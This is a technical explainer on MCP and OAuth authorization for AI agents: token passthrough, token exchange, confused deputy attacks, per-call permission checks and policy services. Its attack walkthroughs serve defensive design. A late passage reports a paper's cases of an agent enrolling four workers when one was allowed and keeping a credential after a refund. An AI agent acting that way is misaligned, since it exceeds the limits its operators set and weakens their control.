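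None of these checks helps if the thief takes over the assistant, which holds the secret and receives a valid login token from everyone who uses it. The thief could then make exchanges for each of those people until their tokens expire. This is a serious breach, but a smaller one than the theft of a service identity that can read all 10,000 documents, because the thief gets only what the people who used the assistant that day could read.

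## Why does MCP forbid a server to forward the client's token?

Suppose the company puts an MCP server between the assistant and the document store, so that every agent its staff use can reach the store through the same `read_document` tool. The server keeps no documents itself, so when the assistant calls the tool with the argument 7412, the server has to call the store's API (the upstream API), which requires a credential. The assistant's call came with a token that has Ana as its subject, which the server could forward with about one line of code.

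MCP forbids a server to forward the client's token. The store needs to know that the request is Ana's, and the token contains her name, but the store can get her name in another way, and forwarding the token causes problems.

### Two roles and two tokens

An MCP server that fronts another service has two roles in OAuth. Toward the assistant it is a resource server, and toward the store it is a client. Model Context Protocol's *Authorization Security Considerations*, part of the protocol's official specification, describes the upstream token as a separate one that the upstream API's own authorization server issues. In Ana's case the two tokens would look like this:

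| Field | Token the assistant sends to the MCP server | Token the MCP server sends to the store |
|---|---|---|
| `sub` | Ana | Ana |
| `aud` | the MCP server | the document store |
| `client_id` | the assistant | the MCP server |
| `scope` | use the document tools | read documents |

Ana is the subject of both tokens, so the store can still look up her 120 documents. The company's login system can issue both, and the MCP server can get the second through token exchange. If the store were an outside firm's product, that firm's authorization server would have to issue the second token. Ana would approve the access in her browser, and the MCP server would keep the firm's token and use it whenever a call arrived with her MCP token.

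Model Context Protocol's *Security Best Practices*, a companion guide from the protocol's maintainers, uses the term "token passthrough" for a server that accepts a token without checking that it was the intended recipient and then passes the token on. The audience field already blocks most of this. Let $A$ be the set of services in a token's audience field, $m$ the MCP server and $s$ the store. If both check the audience, forwarding works only when

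$$m \in A \quad \text{and} \quad s \in A$$

If a token is issued for only the MCP server or only the store, the other one rejects it. But some authorization servers, including Keycloak, can put several audiences in one token, so a developer who wanted to avoid the token exchange could request a token for both. Both would accept that token, so only the separate ban on forwarding rules out passing it from the server to the store.

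### How a client gets a token for the right server

The maintainers name each revision of MCP by its date, and the current one is 2026-07-28. Model Context Protocol's *Authorization* (2026) sets out the steps for servers that clients reach over HTTP, the protocol of the web. (In the specification MUST marks a binding rule, SHOULD a strong recommendation and MAY an option.)

The assistant may never have dealt with this MCP server before, so it first has to find out which authorization server to ask. It sends a request with no token, and the MCP server refuses:

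```
HTTP/1.1 401 Unauthorized
WWW-Authenticate: Bearer resource_metadata="<address of the metadata document>",
                         scope="documents.use"
```

The metadata document must list at least one authorization server. Model Context Protocol's *Authorization Server Discovery* (2026) allows an MCP server to publish the document at a standard location instead, and clients must be able to find it either way. The assistant picks an authorization server from the list, here the company's login system, and fetches a second document that describes it. The issuer name in that second document must be identical to the one the assistant used to build that document's address. If a document from `attacker.example` gives its issuer as `honest.example`, the assistant must discard it.

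This arrangement lets the MCP server choose which address the client fetches next. A malicious server could supply one inside the client's own network, such as the address of the internal service that gives cloud computers their credentials. A client running on a company's servers might fetch that address and leak the response in an error message. The Model Context Protocol guidance therefore recommends that clients refuse private network addresses.

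The assistant also needs an identifier at the login system. An administrator may have registered the assistant in advance. Otherwise, it can use the address of a Client ID Metadata Document, a public document that describes it. In an older method, dynamic client registration, the assistant registers itself on the spot.

Now the assistant sends Ana's browser to the login system with a request like this:

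```
GET /authorize?response_type=code
  &client_id=<the assistant>
  &scope=documents.use
  &resource=https%3A%2F%2Fdocs-mcp.example
  &code_challenge=<hash of a secret the assistant keeps>
  &code_challenge_method=S256
```

After Ana approves, the login system sends her browser back to the assistant with a one-time code. To exchange the code for a token, the assistant must send the secret that produced the hash, so a thief who intercepts the code can't redeem it. MCP requires this technique, called PKCE.

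The login system should also return its own name in a field called `iss`. Before the assistant sends the code anywhere, it must compare this name with the issuer it recorded at the start. This prevents a mix-up attack, in which someone who runs one of the assistant's login systems gets the assistant to send them a code from an honest one. When `iss` is missing, the assistant must reject the response if the login system has announced that it includes the field, and otherwise proceeds without the check. The maintainers expect to make the field compulsory in a later revision.

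### The resource parameter

The `resource` line, defined in *Resource Indicators for OAuth 2.0* (RFC 8707), identifies the MCP server the client wants the token for. The client must include this line, with the server's full address, both when it asks for approval and when it trades the code for the token.

Suppose Ana connects the assistant to a free travel planner whose MCP server belongs to a thief, and the server's metadata names the company's login system as its authorization server. Without the `resource` line, the login system might issue a token that several company services accept, and the assistant would send that token to the thief. With it, the login system can refuse because it doesn't recognise the thief's server, or issue a token whose only audience is that server. Either way, the thief gets no token that works at the document store. Model Context Protocol's *Key Changes* (2025)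 gives this reason for making the parameter compulsory for clients.

However, this protection depends on the authorization server. Clients must send the parameter whether or not the authorization server supports it, and some authorization servers ignore it, as Entra does in the on-behalf-of flow. An authorization server that ignores the parameter may issue a token that doesn't identify the MCP server. The MCP server must then reject the token or find another way to verify that the token was meant for it, and the rules don't specify one.

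### What the server must refuse

The assistant sends its token in a header with every HTTP request and must never put it in the URL. The MCP server checks the token each time and must return a 401 error if the token is invalid or expired. Under the Model Context Protocol rules, a server may accept only tokens meant for itself and "MUST NOT accept or transit any other tokens". "Transit" covers forwarding, and the security considerations repeat the ban specifically for upstream calls.

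A valid token may still lack the scope for an operation. If Ana asks the assistant to delete a draft and its token doesn't allow that, the server should return a 403 error that lists the required scope. The assistant then requests a new token that combines its existing scopes with the new one, so it can still read. This is convenient, but by evening the token may permit every kind of operation Ana has needed that day, and the assistant can use all of them in a task that needs only one.

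### What goes wrong when a server forwards tokens

The maintainers give several reasons for the ban, which hold up to different degrees.

The first reason given is that forwarding lets a client bypass controls such as rate limits. Suppose the MCP server lets an agent read 20 documents an hour for each person, so that a runaway agent can't copy everything that person may see. The store has no such limit, because people reading in a browser have never needed one. If the MCP server forwards the assistant's token, that token must be one the store accepts. A compromised assistant could then skip the MCP server, call the store directly and read all 120 of Ana's documents in a minute. If the MCP server uses a separate token for the store, the store rejects the assistant's token and the limit holds.

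This argument has a gap, because the ban does not stop the login system from giving the assistant a store token in some other way, such as through a token exchange that the assistant requests itself. The company also has to configure the login system to refuse that request, and the MCP rules do not cover how the login system (the authorization server) works.

The guidance also warns of misleading logs. Suppose a bug makes the MCP server mix up two simultaneous calls and fetch document 7413 for Ana, although the model correctly wrote 7412. A forwarded token still has the assistant in `client_id`, so the store's log shows the assistant requesting 7413, and investigators would waste time examining the model. If the MCP server used its own token, the log would show the server as the requester.

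Separate tokens have a drawback here too, because without a nested `act` field the store's log doesn't show the agent behind the MCP server. So either arrangement can leave the agent or the MCP server out of that log. Leaving out the agent is better, because the MCP server can log which agent called it. A server that accepts upstream tokens may not be able to do that, since those tokens can be in a format it can't read.

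The strongest argument against forwarding is that it makes stolen tokens more useful to an attacker. Suppose a company runs a dozen MCP servers that all accept the same token and pass it on. An attacker who breaks into the server for the canteen menu can collect the token of everyone who uses it, and use those tokens to read contracts. A break-in at any of the twelve servers could therefore expose the contracts. If each server accepts only tokens issued for itself, the collected tokens work only for the canteen menu.

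A thief can also use a server that forwards tokens as a relay. Suppose someone outside the company steals a token for the store, which accepts connections only from the company's network. If an internet-facing MCP server forwards whatever token it receives, the thief can reach the store through that server. The audience check prevents this because the MCP server rejects tokens issued for the store.

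Neither rule helps much if the attacker breaks into the MCP server that sits in front of the store, because that server can obtain store tokens for its users just as the assistant could.

The last reason is more about design than security. A server that only relays requests today may need controls later. If its clients already hold tokens for the store, the company will have to revoke all those tokens before any new control can work.

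### Consent given to one program and used by another

The guidance uses the term "confused deputy" for a narrower attack than the one Hardy described. The narrower attack doesn't involve forwarding a token, so a server that obeys the ban can still be vulnerable to it.

Suppose the MCP server also offers tools for an outside e-signature service. The service's authorization server doesn't let programs register themselves, so the company registered the MCP server there once, under the fixed client ID `mcp-proxy`. The MCP server uses that ID for every agent. On its own side it does let agents register themselves. The attack then runs as follows:

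1. Ana connects the assistant to the e-signature tools. The e-signature service asks whether she allows access by `mcp-proxy`. She approves, and the service leaves a cookie in her browser that records her consent.
2. An attacker registers a program with the MCP server and gives an address they control as the place to send authorization codes.
3. The attacker emails Ana a link that starts a login for this program.
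4. Ana clicks the link. The service finds the cookie for `mcp-proxy`, skips its consent screen and returns a code to the MCP server.
5. The MCP server trades that code for a token to Ana's e-signature account. It then creates an authorization code of its own and sends it to the attacker's address.
6. The attacker trades this second code for an MCP token with Ana as its subject, and can now sign documents in her name.

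Ana consented to the MCP server acting on behalf of the assistant, but the e-signature service recorded her consent for the MCP server in general, and the server then let an attacker use it. PKCE doesn't help, because the attacker started the login and knows the secret. A permission check on each document doesn't help either, because the e-signature service receives a genuine token for Ana, and she is allowed to sign her own documents.

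To prevent the attack, the MCP server must itself ask the user to approve each client before it sends the browser on to the e-signature service. Model Context Protocol's *Security Best Practices* shows the order of steps. The server keeps a list of the client IDs that each user has approved. If the ID in the link is not on Ana's list, she sees a page with the program's name, the permissions it requests and the address that will receive the code. The server must also check that this address exactly matches the registered one. It must wait for her approval before recording that a login is under way, because otherwise a crafted link could bypass the page.

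The attacker can call the program "Company Assistant", so the page protects Ana only if she notices the strange address. That is probably why the rules require the page to show it.

The attack requires the fixed ID, the self-registration, the cookie and the missing consent page together. The July 2026 revision discourages self-registration in favor of Client ID Metadata Documents, but that alone would not make a proxy safe, because an attacker can publish a document about their own program as easily as they can register it. The Model Context Protocol security rules require consent for each "dynamically registered client", and a cautious developer would also require it for clients identified by a metadata document.

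### From no rules to the current ones

The Agentic AI Foundation, which hosts the protocol, explains in a post that the designers originally pictured one application, such as Claude Desktop, talking to a program on the same computer. There was little need to identify the caller. The first version left out authorization, and Model Context Protocol's *Overview* (2024) allowed clients and servers to agree on their own schemes.

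| Revision | What changed for authorization |
|---|---|
| 2024-11-05 | No authorization in the core protocol |
| 2025-03-26 | First rules based on OAuth 2.1; an MCP server could issue its own tokens |
| 2025-06-18 | MCP servers became resource servers; clients had to send `resource`; ban on token passthrough |
| 2025-11-25 | More ways to find the authorization server; scopes requested step by step; Client ID Metadata Documents |
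| 2026-07-28 | Clients must check `iss` if present; credentials tied to their issuer; dynamic client registration deprecated |

MCP's first OAuth rules came in March 2025. Model Context Protocol (2025) used an example in which the MCP server was also the authorization server. Clients found the login page by removing the path from the MCP server's address, so in practice the two servers had to share a host. If the MCP server provided access to an outside service, it could obtain that service's token for the user and issue its own token, tied to the first. This revision already described two tokens, but it had no rule requiring a server to check a token's audience or forbidding it to forward a token it received.

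The June 2025 revision supplied both. Parecki (2025), a contributor to the authorization rules, explained that MCP servers no longer had to issue tokens or log users in, because a dedicated authorization server did that. This division was sensible, since a developer who wants to offer a search tool is rarely the right person to write a login system. The new rules in Model Context Protocol (2025) mistakenly required "authorization servers" to accept only tokens valid for their own resources. The surrounding sentences make clear that the requirement was meant for MCP servers, and the November text, in Model Context Protocol (2025), corrects the wording.

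The two later revisions concern the steps before the MCP server receives a token. Model Context Protocol's *Key Changes* (2025) lists two additions from November 2025: support for a second format of authorization server metadata, and a way for servers to ask for scopes as they need them. Model Context Protocol's *Key Changes* (2026) lists the `iss` check and a rule that a client must not reuse credentials from one authorization server at another. It lists no change to the ban on token passthrough, which has stood since June 2025.

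The July 2026 revision also removed sessions. A server that needs to remember something between calls, such as a half-finished contract draft, now gives the client a handle, and the model returns it as an ordinary argument in the next call. Somebody else might obtain or guess the handle, so under the Model Context Protocol guidance, a server must not treat possession of it as proof of identity. The server should store each handle with the user ID from the verified token and refuse the handle when another user presents it. Unlike one of Hardy's capabilities, a handle does not give its holder the right to use it.

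Dhamsania warned in *MCP has tightened its authentication rules four times* (2026) that older servers may not have kept up with the changes. A server from the spring of 2025 could have forwarded tokens without breaking any MCP rule of the time, and a new revision doesn't change software that is already running. Anthropic reported in *Bringing MCP 2026-07-28 to Claude* (2026) that the protocol's development kits were downloaded more than 400 million times a month, four times as many as at the start of the year. A great deal of software therefore has to follow the rules, and surveys of deployed servers would be needed to find out how much of it does.

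### What a compliant server may still do

Authorization in MCP is optional. An operator can run a server that accepts calls from anyone, without a token, and still conform to the protocol. The authorization rules apply only to operators who choose to support authorization, and even for them, following the rules over HTTP is recommended (a SHOULD) rather than required.

Local servers fall outside the rules too. They run as programs on the user's own computer and exchange messages with the client through standard input and output (stdio). They should take their credentials from their environment, typically a key in a configuration file. If Ana put her own key there, the store can apply her permissions. If the IT department copied one key to every laptop, the store can't tell her from anyone else, and each laptop holds a key to all 10,000 documents.

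A remote server that follows every rule has a choice of credential for the upstream call. The specification notes that it "may act as an OAuth client" there, which permits this without requiring it. Token exchange is one way to get the upstream token, and the rules don't prescribe it. Nor do they forbid the server to call the store with its own account or with a fixed key that it uses for everyone:

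| How the MCP server calls the store | Do the MCP rules permit it? | Whose permissions can the store check? |
|---|---|---|
| Forwards the assistant's token | No | Ana's, if the store accepts the token |
| Exchanges Ana's token for a store token | Yes | Ana's |
| Uses a store token that Ana approved separately | Yes | Ana's |
| Uses its own account or a shared key | Yes | The MCP server's |

So a server can obey the ban without respecting Ana's rights. For example, a developer who learns that forwarding is forbidden might replace the forwarded token with a shared key that can read everything. The server would then comply, and its tokens would be safer from theft. But if Ana requested document 7412 without having the right to read it, the store would now return it, whereas before it would have refused.

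*MCP's identity crisis when security theatre meets enterprise reality* (2025), a post on a personal blog, makes its best point about this temptation. It objects that the June 2025 revision forbade token passthrough without providing a standard mechanism for upstream authentication, and that even official implementations couldn't follow the advice. The complaint is partly unfair, because token exchange had already been a standard for five years and the specification did describe the separate upstream token. But exchange works only if the upstream service's authorization server supports it and trusts the company's login system, and many developers have no influence over either. The current revision has the same wording on upstream calls.

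Later work has focused mostly on the first token. *Enterprise-Managed Authorization* (Carleton, 2026) announced a stable extension that lets a company grant access to MCP servers centrally. *The New MCP Roadmap* (Soria Parra and Delimarsky, 2026) listed agent identity and enterprise-ready security among the priorities for coming releases.

One sentence in the security rules does apply to the shared key, requiring MCP servers to "take all necessary steps to ensure no data is returned to unauthorized parties". On a strict reading, a server that fetches document 7412 with a shared key and gives it to Ana without checking her permissions breaks this rule, even if it handles tokens correctly. The specification doesn't define an unauthorized party or describe the steps. A server that uses a shared key therefore has to find out for itself, on every call, whether Ana may read the document the model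 has picked.

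## How does a service decide about each record the model names?

Ana's request has reached the document store as a call to read document 7412, with a token that has the right audience and Ana as its subject. The store still has to decide whether Ana may read this document. *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* (Surapani, Kakitapelli and colleagues, 2026), a review of 89 sources, argues that this decision should be made at each tool call. Security engineers have long called this principle complete mediation, meaning that a program checks every access, however broad the credential issued at the start.

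### The order of checks on one call

The store's function for reading a document might look like this:

```
function read_document(request):
    token = verify(request.authorization_header)
            # signature, issuer, expiry, audience
    if token is invalid:
        return 401 invalid_token

    if "documents.read" not in token.scope:
        return 403 insufficient_scope

    user  = token.sub              # from the token
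    agent = token.act.sub          # from the token
    id    = request.arguments.id   # written by the model

    if not user_may_read(user, id):
        return 404 not_found

    if agent exists and not agent_may_read(agent, id):
        return 403 closed_to_agent

    return load_document(id)
```

The store has to verify the signature first, because until then `sub` is only text that the caller sent. It checks the scope next, because it can reject a call for the wrong kind of operation without a lookup. It looks up document 7412 only after both checks pass, once for Ana and once for the assistant.

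The store skips the last check for an impersonation token because the token has no `act` field. This is a practical reason for the login system to require delegation.

The model supplied only the document number to this function. The tool's definition should have no field for the requester's name, because the model would fill that in too. A tool such as `share_document(id, recipient)` can reasonably take a person's name, but only the recipient's.

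The check must also cover everything the call will return. If a tool accepts a list of document numbers, the store has to check the user's permission for each one. If it accepts an attachment number, the store has to find the document the attachment belongs to and check the user's permission for that document. If `read_document` has this check but `read_attachment` doesn't, any user can read the appendices to contracts they aren't allowed to open.

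### The overlap of three sets of rights

A call succeeds only if it passes all of these checks, so the assistant's effective rights are the overlap of three sets:

$$E = U \cap S \cap L$$

$U$, $S$ and $L$ are sets of (operation, record) pairs, such as (read, 7412). $U$ contains what Ana may do, $S$ contains what the token's scope permits, and $L$ contains what the company has approved the assistant to do.

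Ana may read 120 documents. The scope `documents.read` permits reading in general, so it covers all 10,000. Suppose the legal department has approved the assistant for the company's 300 contracts, and 45 of Ana's 120 documents are contracts. The number of documents that a call can return then depends on what the store checks:

| What the store checks | Documents a call for Ana can return | Documents among these that Ana may not read |
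|---|---|---|
| The token and its scope only | 10,000 | 9,880 |
| The agent's limit, without Ana's rights | 300 | 255 |
| Ana's rights, without the agent's limit | 120 | 0 |
| Ana's rights and the agent's limit | 45 | 0 |

Reducing the assistant's access from 10,000 documents to the 120 Ana can open removes the confused deputy problem. Reducing it further to 45 gives Ana some protection from the assistant's mistakes. Her other 75 documents might include her own salary letters, which the assistant doesn't need to summarise contracts. The drawback is that Ana has to open those 75 documents herself.

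Limiting the agent doesn't remove the need to check Ana's permissions. If a company only restricts its assistant to 300 contracts, the assistant exposes fewer contracts but is still a confused deputy, because Ana could use it to read 255 that she isn't allowed to see. Surapani and colleagues point out that the user and the company that runs the agent can each forbid something the other would allow.

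Suppose the model carries over a wrong document number, and every document is equally likely. With a service identity and no further check, 98.8% of such errors would return a document that Ana may not read. With both checks, 99.55% would return nothing, and the rest would return one of the 45. Real errors are less random because a model tends to confuse similar documents. More of them will therefore fall among Ana's own contracts, where they produce a wrong summary but not a leak.

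If an MCP server is between the assistant and the store, the store can't apply the assistant's limit under the current-actor rule, because the store's token has the MCP server as its current actor. The MCP server can apply the limit, because the token it received has the assistant in `client_id`. If the MCP server checks that each document is one of the 300 contracts and the store checks that it is one of Ana's 120 documents, the assistant can still reach only the 45 documents that pass both checks, provided that it has no other route to the store.

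### Why scopes fall short, and what RFC 9396 adds

A scope could name a single document, as in `documents.read:7412`. With separate scopes for reading, editing and deleting, the store would need 30,000 scopes, and Ana's token would need to list 120 of them just for reading. That list would stay the same until the token expired, even if Ana's permissions changed. AuthZed's *MCP and OAuth 2.1* argues more generally that a scope cannot determine which of millions of resources an agent may open for a given user. AuthZed sells a permissions service, so it has an interest in that conclusion, but the arithmetic supports it.

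Ibrahim and Li (2026) observe in *Overlaying Governance* that scopes limit what an application may do on a user's behalf but do not define what the user may do. When Ana approves `documents.read`, she lets the assistant use whatever reading rights she has, but the store can't determine those rights from her approval.

Lodderstedt, Richer and Campbell, in *OAuth 2.0 Rich Authorization Requests*, usually called RFC 9396, address the first difficulty. They consider scopes good enough for a request such as reading someone's profile, but not for a transfer of 45 euros to a particular merchant. Their standard adds a parameter, `authorization_details`, which holds a list of structured requests. For the supplier's contract, the list might have one entry:

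```json
"authorization_details": [
  {
    "type": "company_document",
    "actions": ["read"],
    "identifier": "7412"
  }
]
```

The `type` field determines which other fields may appear, and the authorization server must reject types it doesn't recognise. After approval, the authorization server must make the details available to the resource server, for example inside the token.

Often the client can't name the record in advance. In one of the standard's examples, an application requests read access to a medical record without knowing its number. The user chooses a record during approval, and the authorization server adds its identifier to the token. Ana's assistant could request access to one contract the same way. The login system would show her a list, she would pick 7412, and the assistant would get a token for that contract alone. If the model then wrote 7413 by mistake, the store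 would reject the request, even if Ana is allowed to read both.

In the formula, the standard shrinks $S$ from 10,000 documents to one and leaves $U$ unchanged. The login system records that Ana agreed to let the assistant read document 7412, but it may have no access to the store's permissions, so the store must still check whether she can read the document herself. *AuthZEN Request/Response Profile for OAuth 2.0 Rich Authorization Requests* (Brossard, Gazitt and Babeanu, 2024) proposes a format the login system could use to get that answer from a policy service before it issues the token. The answer could still go out of date before the token expires.

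A task that compares 30 contracts would need 30 approvals or one broad one, and people stop reading an approval page they see 30 times. RFC 9396 also provides no general way to tell which of two requests is broader, because each type has its own fields and rules. It therefore suits a payment or a signature, where one approval covers one serious act, but it poorly suits a task that reads many records.

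### Where the check on Ana's rights can run

The document store probably has permission code already, because it has to decide what Ana sees in her browser. If the MCP server calls the store's API with a token that represents her, that code also checks the assistant's requests. Ibrahim and Li recommend reusing existing rules, since developers would have to update a second set written for agents whenever the first changed. The developer should still test that the API enforces the rules, because some older products hide forbidden documents on the web page but don't check permissions in the API behind it.

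The database can also apply the rule. PostgreSQL, a widely used open-source database, has a feature called row-level security, in which an administrator attaches a condition to a table and the database adds it to every query:

```sql
ALTER TABLE documents ENABLE ROW LEVEL SECURITY;

CREATE POLICY readers_only ON documents FOR SELECT
USING (id IN (SELECT document_id FROM readers
              WHERE user_id = current_setting('app.user')));
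```

Before each query, the store's code sets `app.user` to the subject of the verified token. A request for every document then returns only Ana's 120 rows, and a request for any other document returns nothing, as if it didn't exist. The database applies this check to every query, so a developer can't forget it in one function.

Row-level security can fail without an error when misconfigured. By default, the policies don't apply to the table's owner, and they never apply to a superuser. Many applications log in to the database as the owner, so a correct policy may have no effect. Applications also reuse database connections, so if the code sets `app.user` for the whole connection instead of one transaction, the next person's query may run with Ana's permissions.

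A tool that lets the model write its own SQL creates a worse problem, because the model could write a statement that changes `app.user` to the legal director. The model would then once again be supplying the requester's identity. Such a tool needs a connection that logs in under Ana's own database account.

Companies with many services can keep the rules in a separate policy service. Google built a well-known one called Zanzibar, and OpenFGA is an open-source system of the same design. Both derive permissions from stored relationships between people, groups and objects. Ibrahim and Li write the test as

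$$\mathrm{Check}(u, \ell, o) \iff u \in \mathrm{Users}(o, \ell)$$

Here $u$ is a user, $\ell$ a relation such as "viewer", $o$ an object, and $\mathrm{Users}(o, \ell)$ everyone who has that relation to the object. The service works out this set by following relationships such as these:

```
ana                           is a member of   group purchasing
members of group purchasing   are viewers of   folder suppliers
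folder suppliers              is the parent of document 7412
```

Because a rule lets viewers of a folder view its contents, the service finds a path from Ana to 7412 and returns yes. When Ana moves to another department, an administrator deletes the first line, and she loses access to every document she could reach only through that line.

The store and the policy service need a common format for their messages. Gazitt, Brossard and Tulshibagwale (2026), in *Authorization API 1.0*, define one, known as AuthZEN after the OpenID working group that produced it. A request contains a subject, an action and a resource, and the reply contains a decision, true or false. One message can hold several requests, so the store can check Ana and the assistant together:

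```json
{
  "action":   { "name": "can_read" },
  "resource": { "type": "document", "id": "7412" },
  "evaluations": [
    { "subject": { "type": "user",  "id": "ana" } },
    { "subject": { "type": "agent", "id": "assistant" } }
  ],
  "options": { "evaluations_semantic": "deny_on_first_deny" }
}
```

The option makes the service stop at the first refusal, so the call goes ahead only if both decisions are true. Another option, `permit_on_first_permit`, stops at the first approval. Using it here would allow access to the union of the two sets, $120 + 300 - 45 = 375$ documents, including 255 that Ana has no right to access.

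The policy service returns a refusal with HTTP status 200 because the request itself succeeded, so code that reads only the status would treat every refusal as permission. The service also relies on the store to send the right subject, and can't detect a store that takes Ana's name from the wrong place. It adds a network call to each read, and if that call times out, the store should refuse the read.

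For a single product with sound permission code, that code is the best choice. Row-level security is a good second check behind it and the natural choice for reports and free-form queries. A policy service becomes worthwhile when several products must apply the same permissions to the same people and folders.

### When the MCP server holds one shared key

All of these arrangements need Ana's identity. With one shared key, the store never receives it, so the MCP server has to do every check itself.

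To decide for itself whether a user may read a record, a service needs the access rules of the store that holds it. The store may grant access through folders, groups, sharing links and temporary exceptions, and a developer has to reproduce all of them and notice when the store's maker changes one. If the store has an operation that reports whether a named user may read a record, the service should call it instead of copying the rules. Checking with a policy service that the store also uses would work too.

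A server that uses a shared key needs to check permissions in every tool. Babeanu, in *The missing piece in MCP Authorization*, recommends a wrapper around each tool that consults a policy service before the tool runs. If the developer leaves one tool unwrapped, Ana can use that tool to get documents she isn't allowed to see. If the server used a token for Ana instead, the store would still refuse to return them.

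Cached results can reach a user without going through the wrapper. The July 2026 revision of MCP lets a server mark results as reusable for a certain time, either by one user or by several. *MCP in production* (Kearns, 2026) lists caching one user's results as shareable among the common mistakes. If the server marks the text of record 7412 as shareable, a colleague's request could get it from the cache without any check.

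Kearns also recommends that the server's credential reach only what its tools need, and that reading and writing use separate paths. GitHub, for example, runs its MCP server read-only for its automated workflows and sends changes through a separate job with its own permissions. Under this advice, the company's server would have a key that can read only the 300 contracts. A missed check could then expose 255 contracts to Ana instead of 9,880 documents, but the server's own code would still be the only barrier.

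### Searches, lists and totals

Ana rarely types a document number. She describes what she wants, and the model calls a search tool that returns titles and extracts. A check on `read_document` comes too late to protect these, and a title such as "Closure of the Leeds warehouse" can reveal a secret by itself. The search tool therefore has to remove results Ana isn't allowed to see before the model receives them. Once a forbidden extract is in the model's context, it can influence any later answer, and nobody can reliably undo that.

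A service can search first and check each result afterwards. If Ana's documents were spread evenly through the results, 1.2% of them would be hers, and the service would have to examine about 833 results to fill a page of ten. If it could return only the 45 documents that the assistant may read for her, it would have to examine about 2,222. Ana's searches will mostly concern purchasing, so a larger share of the results will pass the check. If the developer's code checks only the first ten results and removes nine, the model may answer as though only one contract exists.

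The service can also fetch the list of documents Ana may read first and search only those. Babeanu does this with AuthZEN's resource search, a request that leaves out the document number and returns every document the subject may read. This works well for 120 documents, but for a director who can read 8,000, the service would have to fetch 8,000 document numbers, page by page, for every search.

Counts and totals need the same treatment. If the search tool reports "3 results, 0 visible to you" for "redundancy plan purchasing", Ana learns that three such documents exist. An average salary over all records reveals something about people whose records the user can't open. Row-level security handles these cases well because the database removes forbidden rows before it counts or adds anything.

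Search indexes can also apply outdated permissions, because they usually store copies of each document's text and list of readers. Suppose a nightly job rebuilds the index at 02:00, and an administrator removes Ana from a supplier project at 09:00. The index still lists her as a reader, so the search tool would show her the project's documents until the next rebuild, 17 hours later.

The service can fix this by using the index only to find candidates, then checking each one against the store's current permissions. This removes documents Ana has lost access to. It still misses documents she has gained access to since 02:00, because the search doesn't return them, but that error only hides them from her for a day.

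The text in the index can also be out of date. Suppose a lawyer deleted a sensitive paragraph from a contract at 08:00 and then gave Ana access. The permission check succeeds, but the extract from the index may still contain the paragraph. The service can avoid this by taking the extract from the store after the check.

### Rights that change during a task

Comparing suppliers may take the assistant forty minutes and a hundred calls. The store looks up Ana's rights at every call, so if an administrator withdraws one of those rights midway, the change applies from the next call.

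A policy service that keeps copies of its data on many machines can wrongly allow access when a copy is out of date. For example, if an administrator removes Ana from the readers of a contract at 10:06 and a lawyer adds a confidential clause at 10:07, a machine with a copy of the permissions from 10:05 would let Ana read the new clause. Zanzibar prevents this by storing a marker with each version of a document, so that the check uses permissions at least as recent as the text.

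A check at the store can't take back what the assistant has already read. If the assistant fetched the contract at 10:05, the text stays in the model's context, and the model can quote it at 10:30 even if Ana has lost access by then. The program around the model could repeat the check before the final answer and start again without the documents that fail. This usually isn't worth the trouble for reads, since Ana could have read the contract herself at 10:05. For a change such as a payment, the service should check permissions when it makes the change, however recently it approved a related read.

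### Records and resources that come from an earlier call

A permitted call often leads to new records. Contract 7412 may refer to an older agreement, number 7390, and the model may try to read that next. The reference doesn't give Ana the right to read 7390, so the store runs the same checks again. An MCP server's handles need the same checks, and Kearns advises that an expired handle should simply fail.

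When the assistant saves its summary as a new document, the store assigns it an owner. If the MCP server used its own account, the server owns the document, and the whole company may be able to read it by default. If the server used a token for Ana, she owns it. The assistant is limited to 300 contracts, which don't include the new summary, so the company also needs a rule that lets an agent reopen what it created for the same user.

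Some new resources grant access of their own. A sharing link to a contract works for anyone who has it, without a login, so the store cannot later check who is reading the contract. An API key or a cloud computer can allow operations that were not part of the original request. Zhu and Wang (2026) argue in *Runtime Authorization for Resources Acquired by AI Agents* that creating such a resource and allowing the agent to use it require separate decisions.

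In one paper's example, a task is allowed to spend twenty dollars on one isolated, read-only computer. The price, order, scope and delivery receipt are all valid, but the provider delivers a machine with administrator credentials and access to outside networks. The purchase record doesn't show the problem, because the same valid order could have produced the harmless machine. Tracking spending isn't enough either. In another case, the agent enrolls four free workers under four names when the limit was one, and in a third, it gets a refund but keeps the credential.

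Zhu and Wang propose a broker, a program between the agent and the provider, that quarantines whatever the provider returns. The broker reads the provider's records to find out what the resource can do, and compares this with everything the task already holds. If the combination fits the limits, the agent gets a handle that it can use only through the broker, which checks again at every use. The agent never sees the actual credential.

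The reference implementation accepted all 20 harmless sequences of events and rejected all 40 unsafe ones. In 18 further tests with MCP and Docker, a system for running isolated programs, none of the 16 unsafe cases led to an unauthorized start. The researchers defined these cases themselves, and the method's guarantees assume that every acquisition passes through the broker. The tests therefore support the logic of the design, but they don't measure how well it would handle a provider with incomplete records, although the design rejects a resource when evidence is missing.

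An assistant that only reads contracts doesn't need anything this elaborate. The simplest defence is to leave out tools that create links, keys or accounts. If a company does offer them, the tool should set the dangerous properties itself, so that the model can request a sharing link but cannot choose one that works without a login.

### What a refusal reveals

If the store returns 403 (forbidden) for a document that exists and 404 (not found) for one that doesn't, anyone with a valid token can try numbers to find out which documents exist. This reveals much more if the store uses descriptive names such as `acquisition-of-northgate` instead of numbers. The HTTP standard lets a server return 404 to hide a forbidden resource, and GitHub does this for private repositories. The pseudocode does the same when Ana has no right to the document.

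This is why the check on Ana comes before the check on the assistant. In the reverse order, the store might reply that the assistant isn't approved for document 9001, and Ana would learn that 9001 exists and isn't a contract, even if she isn't allowed to read it. Checking the user first means that only people who may read the document see that message, so it can give the real reason and tell Ana to open the document in her browser.

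Hiding documents also makes errors harder to diagnose, because neither Ana nor the support desk can tell a mistyped number from a missing permission. An AuthZEN reply can include one reason for administrators and another for users. In Gazitt and colleagues' example, the administrator's reason identifies the policy that failed, while the user's reason mentions only insufficient privileges. However, their user message includes the code 403, so a store that wants to hide the document's existence has to replace that message.

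With an agent, the refusal also enters the model's context. A vague error may lead the model to try the same document through other tools, and a detailed one may reveal which tool to try. It is probably safest to return a short message that the document isn't available, with an instruction to stop and inform the user. The store enforces its permissions whether or not the model follows that instruction.

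### When the service may ask for more consent

Some refusals are invitations. If Ana has the right and the token is merely too narrow, she can approve a broader one. Zehavi (2026), in *OAuth 2.0 RAR Metadata and Error Remediation*, a draft from the working group that maintains OAuth, distinguishes the errors that a service should return when a valid token falls short. Together with the checks above, they give the following cases:

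| What is missing | Error | Who can supply it |
|---|---|---|
| Scope for the operation | `insufficient_scope` | Ana, by approving the scope |
| A strong enough login | `insufficient_user_authentication` | Ana, by using a second factor |
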